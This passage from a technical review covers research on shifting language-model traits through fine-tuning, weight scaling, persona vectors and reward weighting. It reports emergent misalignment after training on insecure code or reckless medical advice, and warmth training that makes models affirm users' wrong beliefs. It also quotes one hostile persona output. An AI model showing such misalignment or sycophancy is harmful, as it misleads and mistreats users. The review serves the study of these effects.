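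Clarke and colleagues suggest that the model needs contrasting examples. If every example combines Michael with old names, the model can treat old names as part of the task of naming birds. Examples without old names show that the task doesn't require them, so the model associates the old style with Michael instead.

This reversal differs from those in steering experiments, where the text often becomes incoherent at high steering strengths. It also depends on the amount of data. With 100,000 examples instead of 30,000, one model learned to answer in German in one run with no clean data.

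### Training steps as the dial

A developer can also keep the data fixed and vary how long the model trains on it. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned 12 open-weight models on insecure code for about 40 steps and saved copies along the way. The models completed 240 sentences, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". A judge model scored the completions from 0 to 10, and the researchers compared them with completions from models trained on secure code.

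In DeepSeek-V3.1, the gap between the two versions stayed near zero until step 8 and then widened sharply. By that point, the model had learned 93 percent of the coding task. Qwen3-235B's last safe checkpoint came at step 24 in one run and step 12 in another. Only these two models, both with more than 200 billion parameters, became misaligned in both runs.

Reckless medical advice made all 12 models misaligned. This happened much earlier than with code, when the models had learned an average of 38.6 percent of the task, so health advice had the lower threshold here too. As in the OpenAI experiment, the test overlapped with the medical data, because many of the test's sentences concern harm and safety.

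Schreiber and Goldstein define a safe copy as one without a statistically significant gap. Even a steadily widening gap would not be statistically significant at first, so a late onset by this definition doesn't prove a sudden change. For DeepSeek-V3.1, the plotted curve is better evidence.

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found a smoother pattern when they plotted misalignment against training loss, which measures how poorly the model predicts its training examples. In most cases, misalignment rose logarithmically as the loss fell, with some fluctuations. The loss can drop very quickly at the start of training, so a rise in misalignment that looks gradual when plotted against loss may look abrupt when plotted against training steps.

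Training on good examples can quickly undo the change. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model trained on insecure code and trained it on secure code for 35 steps, with four examples per step. Misalignment fell to 0.1 percent. With correct health advice, it fell to 0.5 percent. But such a test may again miss part of the problem. Dubiński and colleagues trained misaligned models on as many as 10,000 helpful chat examples, and the models still gave misaligned answers to prompts with coding cues. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), how well this kind of repair worked depended strongly on the dataset, though the safe financial answers were much longer than the risky ones, which complicates the result.

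### Predicting the shift with persona vectors

Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes a way to track a trait during training and to predict how a dataset will change it. The researchers made difference-of-means vectors for traits such as evil, sycophancy and hallucination (making up facts) in Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. If v̂ is such a vector with length 1, and training moves the average activation from h₀ to h₁, the movement toward the trait is

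(h₁ − h₀) · v̂

For example, a move from (2, 5) to (6, 4) counts as 4 along v̂ = (1, 0), because only the first number matters for the trait.

The researchers also used the vectors before training to estimate how much each example would increase a trait. They then trained models on real chatbot conversations with high estimates, on ones with low estimates, or on a random sample. Models trained on the high-estimate conversations showed more of the trait than those trained on the random sample, and models trained on the low-estimate ones typically showed less. This held even after a language model had removed the conversations that openly showed the trait.

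These three groups form a coarse dial, and behavior usually changes in the expected order across them, but they aren't enough to determine whether equal movements along the vector produce equal changes in behavior. Anthropic judges that the method predicts well which datasets induce which traits, but its summary gives no correlation between the movement of the activations and the later change in the trait. In a related task, Zhang and colleagues used activations from before fine-tuning to predict how harmless a model's answers to each question would be afterward. Their predictions explained 20 to 50 percent of the variation between questions, a correlation of about 0.45 to 0.71.

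Anthropic's researchers also added the vector for a bad trait during training, so that fitting the data required less change to the weights in that direction. The models acquired less of the trait, with little or no loss on MMLU. Steering against the trait after training also reduced the trait but lowered general ability.

### Warmer models make more mistakes

Training for a trait that users like can also have side effects. In the *Nature* paper *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) trained five models, ranging from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o, on 3,667 chatbot responses. GPT-4o had rewritten these responses to sound warmer while keeping their content.

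The experimenters measured warmth with a tool that detects language typical of friends and mentors rather than strangers and examiners. The scores rose sharply during the first two passes through the training data and then leveled off, so warmth did not increase in proportion to training. To measure side effects, they compared how the original models and the versions after two passes answered questions about general knowledge, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine.

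| Question | Extra errors in warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| No added context | 7.4 |
| User shows admiration or deference | 5.2 |
| User is sad | 11.9 |
| User states a wrong belief | 11.0 |
| User states a wrong belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The original models' error rates ranged from 4 to 35 percent, depending on the task. The warm models' error rates were higher by an average of 4.9 to 8.6 percentage points, depending on which of the four tasks was tested, which is less than the 10 to 30 points given in the paper's abstract. Warm models were also about 40 percent more likely to affirm a user's wrong belief.

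Ibrahim and colleagues tested several other explanations for the extra errors. General damage to the models is unlikely, because the warm models did about as well as the originals on MMLU and grade-school math, except for Llama 8B, which lost 8.6 points on MMLU. The warm models also refused harmful requests about as often. Their answers were shorter, averaging 734 characters instead of 877, but their error rate was still 7.0 points higher after correcting for length.

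The most informative control was training three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points above the original models' to 13 points below, and were consistently lower than the warm models'. Fine-tuning itself therefore doesn't explain the warm models' loss of accuracy.

Part of the effect may come from the validating language that the experimenters deliberately included in the warm style, since a model that learns to validate users may also learn to agree with them. The cold style is emotionally neutral, so this control cannot separate the effect of friendliness from that of validation. A version trained to be friendly while plainly correcting mistakes could separate the two.

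Asking for warmth in a system prompt also made models less accurate, but the effect was smaller and less consistent than with training. When users stated wrong beliefs, accuracy fell by as much as 14 points in Qwen 32B and 12 points in Llama 70B. OpenAI intends ChatGPT's warmth setting to change only the tone, and these results suggest this is hard to do. They don't show how much a small increase in warmth would reduce accuracy, because the main comparison uses only two levels of warmth.

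## Scaling a fine-tuned change and training a dial into the model

Developers can get a continuous dial without training a new model for every share of slanted examples. They can fine-tune a model and then scale the change in its weights, or they can train one model on examples labeled with levels and request a level when they use it. Most of the experiments concern personality, style or reward-model scores, not values in the strict sense.

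### Multiplying the change in the weights

*Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022) popularized the formula for scaling. If θ₀ is the list of a model's original weights and θ₁ is the same list after fine-tuning, the change is τ = θ₁ − θ₀, and the adjusted model has the weights

θ(α) = θ₀ + ατ

The dial, α, multiplies the change that fine-tuning made to the model's weights. Setting α to 0 gives the original model, 1 gives the fine-tuned model, 2 doubles the change, and −1 applies it in the opposite direction. The same arithmetic works for a low-rank adapter (LoRA), a compact add-on that stores the change separately from the original weights.

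Every weight changes in proportion to α, but the output may not, because a model's layers multiply one another's results. For example, a network with two weights, a and b, might turn an input x into a × b × x. If fine-tuning raises both weights from 1 to 3, each scaled weight is 1 + 2α, and the output is (1 + 2α)² = 1 + 4α + 4α² times the input.

| α | −1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
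| Each weight | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Output for an input of 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 9 | 25 |

When α is close to 0, the squared term is tiny, so the response is almost linear. Further from 0, each step in α changes the output more. Reversing the whole change returns the output to its starting value.

In real models, the curved terms matter too. *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* (2023) replaced image models with straight-line approximations, which keep only the equivalent of 1 + 4α. Adding fine-tuned changes to the approximations gave significantly lower accuracy than adding them to the real models. But subtracting changes worked better in the approximations. This fits the table, where the squared term interferes at negative settings.

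Scaling a weight change also differs from scaling a steering vector. If a layer multiplies its input h by W, changing W by αΔW adds αΔWh to the output, which varies with the text. An ordinary steering vector adds the same αv at every token. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) proves that fine-tuning and steering can express different functions, and reports that training both together outperformed training either alone.

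### Big Five traits at factors from −1 to 2

Sun, Baek and Kim (2025) tested this dial on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B in *Personality Vector*. They fine-tuned each model ten times, once for the high end and once for the low end of each Big Five trait, with 10,000 dialogues per run. Subtracting the original weights from the fine-tuned weights gave ten vectors per model. They then scaled each vector by 20 factors from 0.1 to 2.0 and added each result to the original weights.

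The models answered the 44 questions of a Big Five questionnaire in free text, as if in an interview, and GPT-4o scored the answers from 1 to 5. On a sample of 400 answers, its scores correlated at 0.92 with human raters' scores.

The correlation between factor and trait score was above 0.9, but even an abrupt switch from low to high scores would give 0.88 over the same settings. The agreeableness scores clearly saturated. Llama started at 4.24, and the fully fine-tuned models scored 1.33 and 4.69. Across the factors, scores ranged from 1.1 to 4.9, so doubling the change moved the scores only about 0.2 points further at either end, where the scale left little room.

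The text could become more extreme even when the score hardly moved. The low-agreeableness model wrote at a factor of 1 that it was only interested in people who could help it, and at a factor of 2 that it would "discard you like the trash you are".

Sun and colleagues also subtracted each vector from Llama once (a factor of −1). With the fine-tuned models' scores, this gives three points on each dial.

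| Trait | Original | High vector, −1 | High vector, +1 | Low vector, −1 | Low vector, +1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 4.24 | 2.28 | 5.00 | 3.44 | 2.06 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.65 | 2.76 | 4.89 | 3.22 | 2.02 |
| Extraversion | 2.80 | 1.35 | 4.48 | 2.75 | 1.95 |
| Agreeableness | 4.24 | 2.60 | 4.69 | 3.60 | 1.33 |
| Neuroticism | 2.57 | 1.30 | 4.38 | 1.75 | 2.20 |

The high vectors behave as a dial should, with nearly equal steps for extraversion (1.45 and 1.68 points), but the low vectors do not. Subtracting a low-openness vector should make the model more open, but openness fell from 4.24 to 3.44, and the other four traits also ended up below their starting points. Subtracting the low-neuroticism vector reduced neuroticism more than adding it did. Sun and colleagues write that subtracting low-trait vectors raised the scores, but this is true only in comparison with subtracting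 high-trait vectors.

They offer a good explanation for the weak results of subtraction. All ten vectors came from training on lively personal dialogue, so they share a component unrelated to any one trait. If the high vector is c + t and the low vector is c − t, where c is the shared component and t is the part specific to openness, subtracting the low vector adds t but also removes c. The models lost some of their ability to converse and gave disclaimers such as "As an AI, I do not have feelings". A judge would probably rate such answers low on most traits.

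General ability held up better when Sun and colleagues added vectors. Scores on AlpacaEval, a test of following instructions, stayed stable for single vectors up to a factor of 2. With five vectors at once, they dropped when the factors added up to more than 2. But AlpacaEval wouldn't detect a change in the other personality traits, and Sun and colleagues noticed that strongly raising neuroticism could make the tone slightly aggressive.

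### Comparison with steering neurons

The experiment's activation-steering method, NPTI, raises the activations of neurons linked to a trait and suppresses those linked to its opposite. It moved agreeableness only between 3.0 and 4.2. Its strengths also ran from 0.1 to 2.0, but they aren't comparable with the weight factors, so part of the difference may come from a weaker intervention. NPTI also selects individual neurons, so the result may not apply to steering vectors.

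The next comparison set all five traits at once. The table shows the correlation between requested and measured levels, averaged over the traits. The text scores come from word counts in a 300-word self-description.

| Method | Llama, questionnaire | Qwen, questionnaire | Llama, text | Qwen, text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt with degree words | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.29 | 0.36 |
| NPTI | 0.43 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
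| Weight vectors | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| Weight vectors, thinned | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.30 | 0.24 |

Thinning sets a random half of the weight changes to zero and doubles the rest, so that the vectors change the same weights less often. Weight vectors beat NPTI on the questionnaire, but simple prompts beat both. Every method did poorly on the self-descriptions.

Sun and colleagues say the correlation fell from above 0.9 to 0.58 because the vectors, whose cosine similarities exceeded 0.3, interfered with each other. That is plausible, since the survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that adding fine-tuned changes works best when they are nearly at right angles. But the factors in this test went only up to 0.4, not 2.0, and a narrower range lowers a correlation even if each vector works as well as before.

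### Blending two opposed models

Subtracting the low vector from the high vector should remove any unwanted component they share, since (c + t) − (c − t) = 2t. *Controllable Style Arithmetic with Language Models* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) builds its dial this way, from the difference between models trained on opposite styles.

Kangaslahti and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Continuous Language Model Interpolation for Dynamic and Controllable Text Generation*, blend the two opposed models instead. They trained two adapters for Llama 2 7B for each of five styles, one per extreme. With Δ₊ and Δ₋ as the two weight changes, the blended model is

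θ(α) = θ₀ + αΔ₊ + (1 − α)Δ₋

Settings of 0 and 1 give the two extremes, and 0.5 is an equal mix of the two. The models continued each of 1,000 story prompts three times, and a classifier estimated the probability that each text showed the style.

Between 0 and 1, the average score rose smoothly for all five styles. The rise was roughly linear for politeness, formality and simplicity, but the scores for sentiment and humor were flat at one or both ends. This is some of the best evidence for a proportionate dial, but an average can rise evenly even if no single text is moderately formal. The simplicity dial may also change the genre, because its simple examples were tiny stories and its complex ones were chapters of novels.

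Side effects were small for most pairs of styles, but mixtures of humor, formality and simplicity were among the exceptions. Blending these styles made the text more neutral in humor and formality, and a model tuned for one of the other styles could score higher on those two than the blend did.

### Asking for 70 percent

A user can't tell from any of this which factor will produce a given level. *Fusian* (Chen and Pan, 2026) tested that directly by requesting percentages of Myers-Briggs traits such as thinking or feeling, mostly from Qwen3 14B, and measuring the resulting percentages with a 50-item questionnaire per trait pair.

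| Method | Average error (points) | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt with a percentage, gpt-5-mini | 14.97 | 0.35 |
| Scaled personality vector | 11.36 | 0.62 |
| Closest saved copy from training | 10.18 | 0.69 |
| Learned mixture of adapters | 6.79 | 0.88 |

The prompt in the table is the better of the two tested. The scaled vectors use Sun and colleagues' method. Their correlation between requested and resulting trait levels was −0.15, so requesting more of the trait tended to give slightly less.

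An error of 11 points is less impressive if the requests covered a narrow range, as they probably did. If they had been spread evenly from 0 to 100, always delivering 50 would have given an average error of 25. The intuition dial moved the wrong way, so it should have done no better than that, but its error was only 16.93.

To build the learned mixture, Chen and Pan first saved an adapter after every training step and kept ten that were stable and evenly spaced in measured intensity. They then used reinforcement learning to train a small network to mix the ten to reach a requested percentage. When they replaced this network with linear interpolation between the two adapters closest to the target, the error rose from 4.95 to 10.02 and the correlation fell from 0.97 to 0.53. So an equal mix of an adapter measured at 60 percent and one measured at 70 percent does not reliably produce 65 percent.

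The learned mixture's advantage is somewhat inflated because the network trained on the same questionnaire used in the final test. The percentage is also a poor measure of intensity because it ignores neutral answers. A model that leans mildly toward feeling on one item and is neutral on the other 49 scores 100 percent.

The saved adapters also show that training steps are an uneven dial. In one run, the feeling score fell from 61 percent at step 3 to 51 percent at step 6. The model had about 96 percent of the trait by step 38 but didn't reach 100 percent until step 119.

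Jin and colleagues, who calibrated their trained add-on against measured trait scores, came closer to the requested levels, with average errors of 4.7 to 6.2 points out of 100 on three models. Those averages include only the targets that calibration found to be reachable, which were 14 to 22 of the 28 per model. The dial was fairly accurate for these targets, but no setting produced the other levels.

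### Training on labeled levels

The alternative is to teach the model what each level means. Dong, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *SteerLM*, did this in four steps:

1. They trained a model to predict seven attributes of a response, including quality, humor and toxicity, each as a whole number from 0 to 9.
2. They used it to label the responses in several datasets.
3. They fine-tuned a language model to write each response from the user's prompt and a string of labels such as "humor:9, toxicity:0".
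4. They had this model write new responses at the highest quality setting, labeled those with the predictor, and trained on them too.

A user then sets the dial by changing the numbers in the string. In the main comparison with other chatbots, quality and helpfulness were always 9 and everything else was 0. The model did slightly better than ChatGPT 3.5, but that result doesn't show whether "humor:6" gives funnier responses than "humor:3".

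Nothing in the third step checks the response either. The model learns to imitate texts that carried a label, and can write something else when a user requests that label. *HelpSteer2* (2024) identifies this weakness and describes a revised version, SteerLM 2.0. Its goal follows from Bayes' rule. For a prompt x, a response y and requested attributes a,

P(y | a, x) ∝ P(y | x) × P(a | x, y)

The last factor is the probability that the response has the requested attributes. SteerLM 2.0 samples several responses from the original SteerLM model and trains the new model to match this distribution more closely. Chang and colleagues' reinforcement learning for text rewriting had a similar aim, since it also rewarded the result and not just imitation.

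Most combinations of attribute levels are also missing from the training data. Seven attributes with ten levels each allow 10 million combinations, and Dong and colleagues trained on about 400,000 conversations. Highly creative but unhelpful answers may be scarce, for example. The fourth step doesn't fill these gaps, because its label strings come only from combinations already in the data.

A newer design builds the controls in from the start of training. Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model with a separate input for 844 features of the upcoming text. The text cannot alter this input, which makes the control hard to override. This control steered the model more strongly than prompts and activation steering steered comparable open models, and it withstood adversarial prompts that defeated those methods. But each feature can only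 be set to on, off or unspecified. During training, a feature counts as on if it is active at all in a passage, so the model never learns to distinguish weak from strong activation.

### Reward weights and trade-off curves

Developers can also define the dial as the relative weight of several goals. If one reward model scores humor and another scores helpfulness, a weight w of 0.7 on humor leaves 0.3 for helpfulness. These weights set the trade-off between the two scores, so a weight of 0.7 does not mean the text should be 70 percent humorous.

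Training a separate model for every weighting is expensive, as *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) points out. *Rewarded soups* (2023) avoids this by fine-tuning one model per reward and averaging their weights:

θ(w) = wθ_humor + (1 − w)θ_helpful

Plotting the humor reward against the helpfulness reward for each w gives a trade-off curve. Ideally, this curve follows the Pareto front, the set of results where a gain in one reward requires a loss in the other.

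A good trade-off curve shows which combinations of rewards are possible, but not how far each step of the dial moves along it. Suppose humor and helpfulness scores always add up to 10. At five evenly spaced weights, one dial gives humor scores of 0, 2.5, 5, 7.5 and 10, and another gives 0, 0.2, 0.5, 1 and 10. Both dials trace the same straight line, but the second makes 9 of its 10 points of change in the last step. To compare the steps, readers need a plot of each reward against the weight w.

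Uneven steps can arise even when training works perfectly. *One Model for All* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a game in which an agent collects wood or fish and can expect 100 items in total. With weights of 0.6 on wood and 0.4 on fish, collecting only wood earns 60, an even split earns 50 and collecting only fish earns 40. The best strategy is all wood whenever the weight on wood is above 0.5 and all fish whenever it is below. In the paper's experiment, agents trained on weighted rewards tended to let one goal dominate. A curved trade-off front gives a smoother but still uneven response. If the front were a quarter circle with a radius of 100, weights of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 on wood would give 0, 32, 71, 95 and 100 units of wood.

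He and colleagues trained a single Llama 2 7B model that takes the reward weights at the start of the prompt. They trained it on the weighted reward plus a penalty that begins when the mean squared error between the rescaled rewards and the requested weights reaches 0.1, a miss of about 0.3 on each reward. The reward weights used in training are 0.1 apart, so the model could treat three neighboring settings alike without penalty.

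They measured control with Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that is 1 when every pair of results is in the requested order. Their specially trained model scored 1.00 both for humor against helpfulness and for harmlessness against helpfulness. Rewarded soups, which simply averages weights, ordered the settings almost as well, scoring 1.00 and 0.96. With 11 settings, 0.96 means that one of the 55 pairs was out of order. However, the specially trained model reached better combinations of rewards.

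Kendall's tau doesn't measure the size of the steps. He et al. also rank each result by the angle between its two rewards, so a setting can rank as more humorous even when humor falls, if helpfulness falls further. The ranking is therefore good evidence that the balance between the rewards shifts, but weaker evidence that each reward changes monotonically.

### Beyond the trained range

Weights can be scaled by any number, and moderate extrapolation often works. Sun and colleagues found stronger traits up to a factor of 2. Kangaslahti and Alvarez-Melis found that many of their style scores kept moving predictably down to about −1 and up to about 2. Past those points, perplexity climbed sharply and the scores became erratic. Text also breaks down under strong activation steering.

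Staying between the original and the fine-tuned model is safer. In *LARA* (2026), perplexity moved monotonically between the two as an adapter's scale rose from 0 to 1. But this is weak evidence about behavior, and other measures can change direction. *Reasoning-Oriented Post-Training and Inference-Time LoRA Rescaling for Audio-Dependent Question Answering* (2026) found that the accuracy of two Qwen-based systems rose with moderate adapter scaling and then fell when the scaling was too large. A setting below the one used in training sometimes gave the best results.

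A trained dial has no natural meaning outside the range of its training labels. A SteerLM user could type "humor:12", but no training example shows what that should produce. Setting reward weights to 1.2 and −0.2 would mean telling the model to be less helpful on purpose, which its training never covered.

He and colleagues tested weights that were absent from training, and their model kept the right order. They correctly call this interpolation, because the training weights included both extremes. With two rewards and training weights spaced 0.1 apart, every new weight is within 0.05 of a trained one. The test shows that the model did not just memorize 11 settings, but a developer who wants a more extreme trait would still need more extreme examples and another training run.
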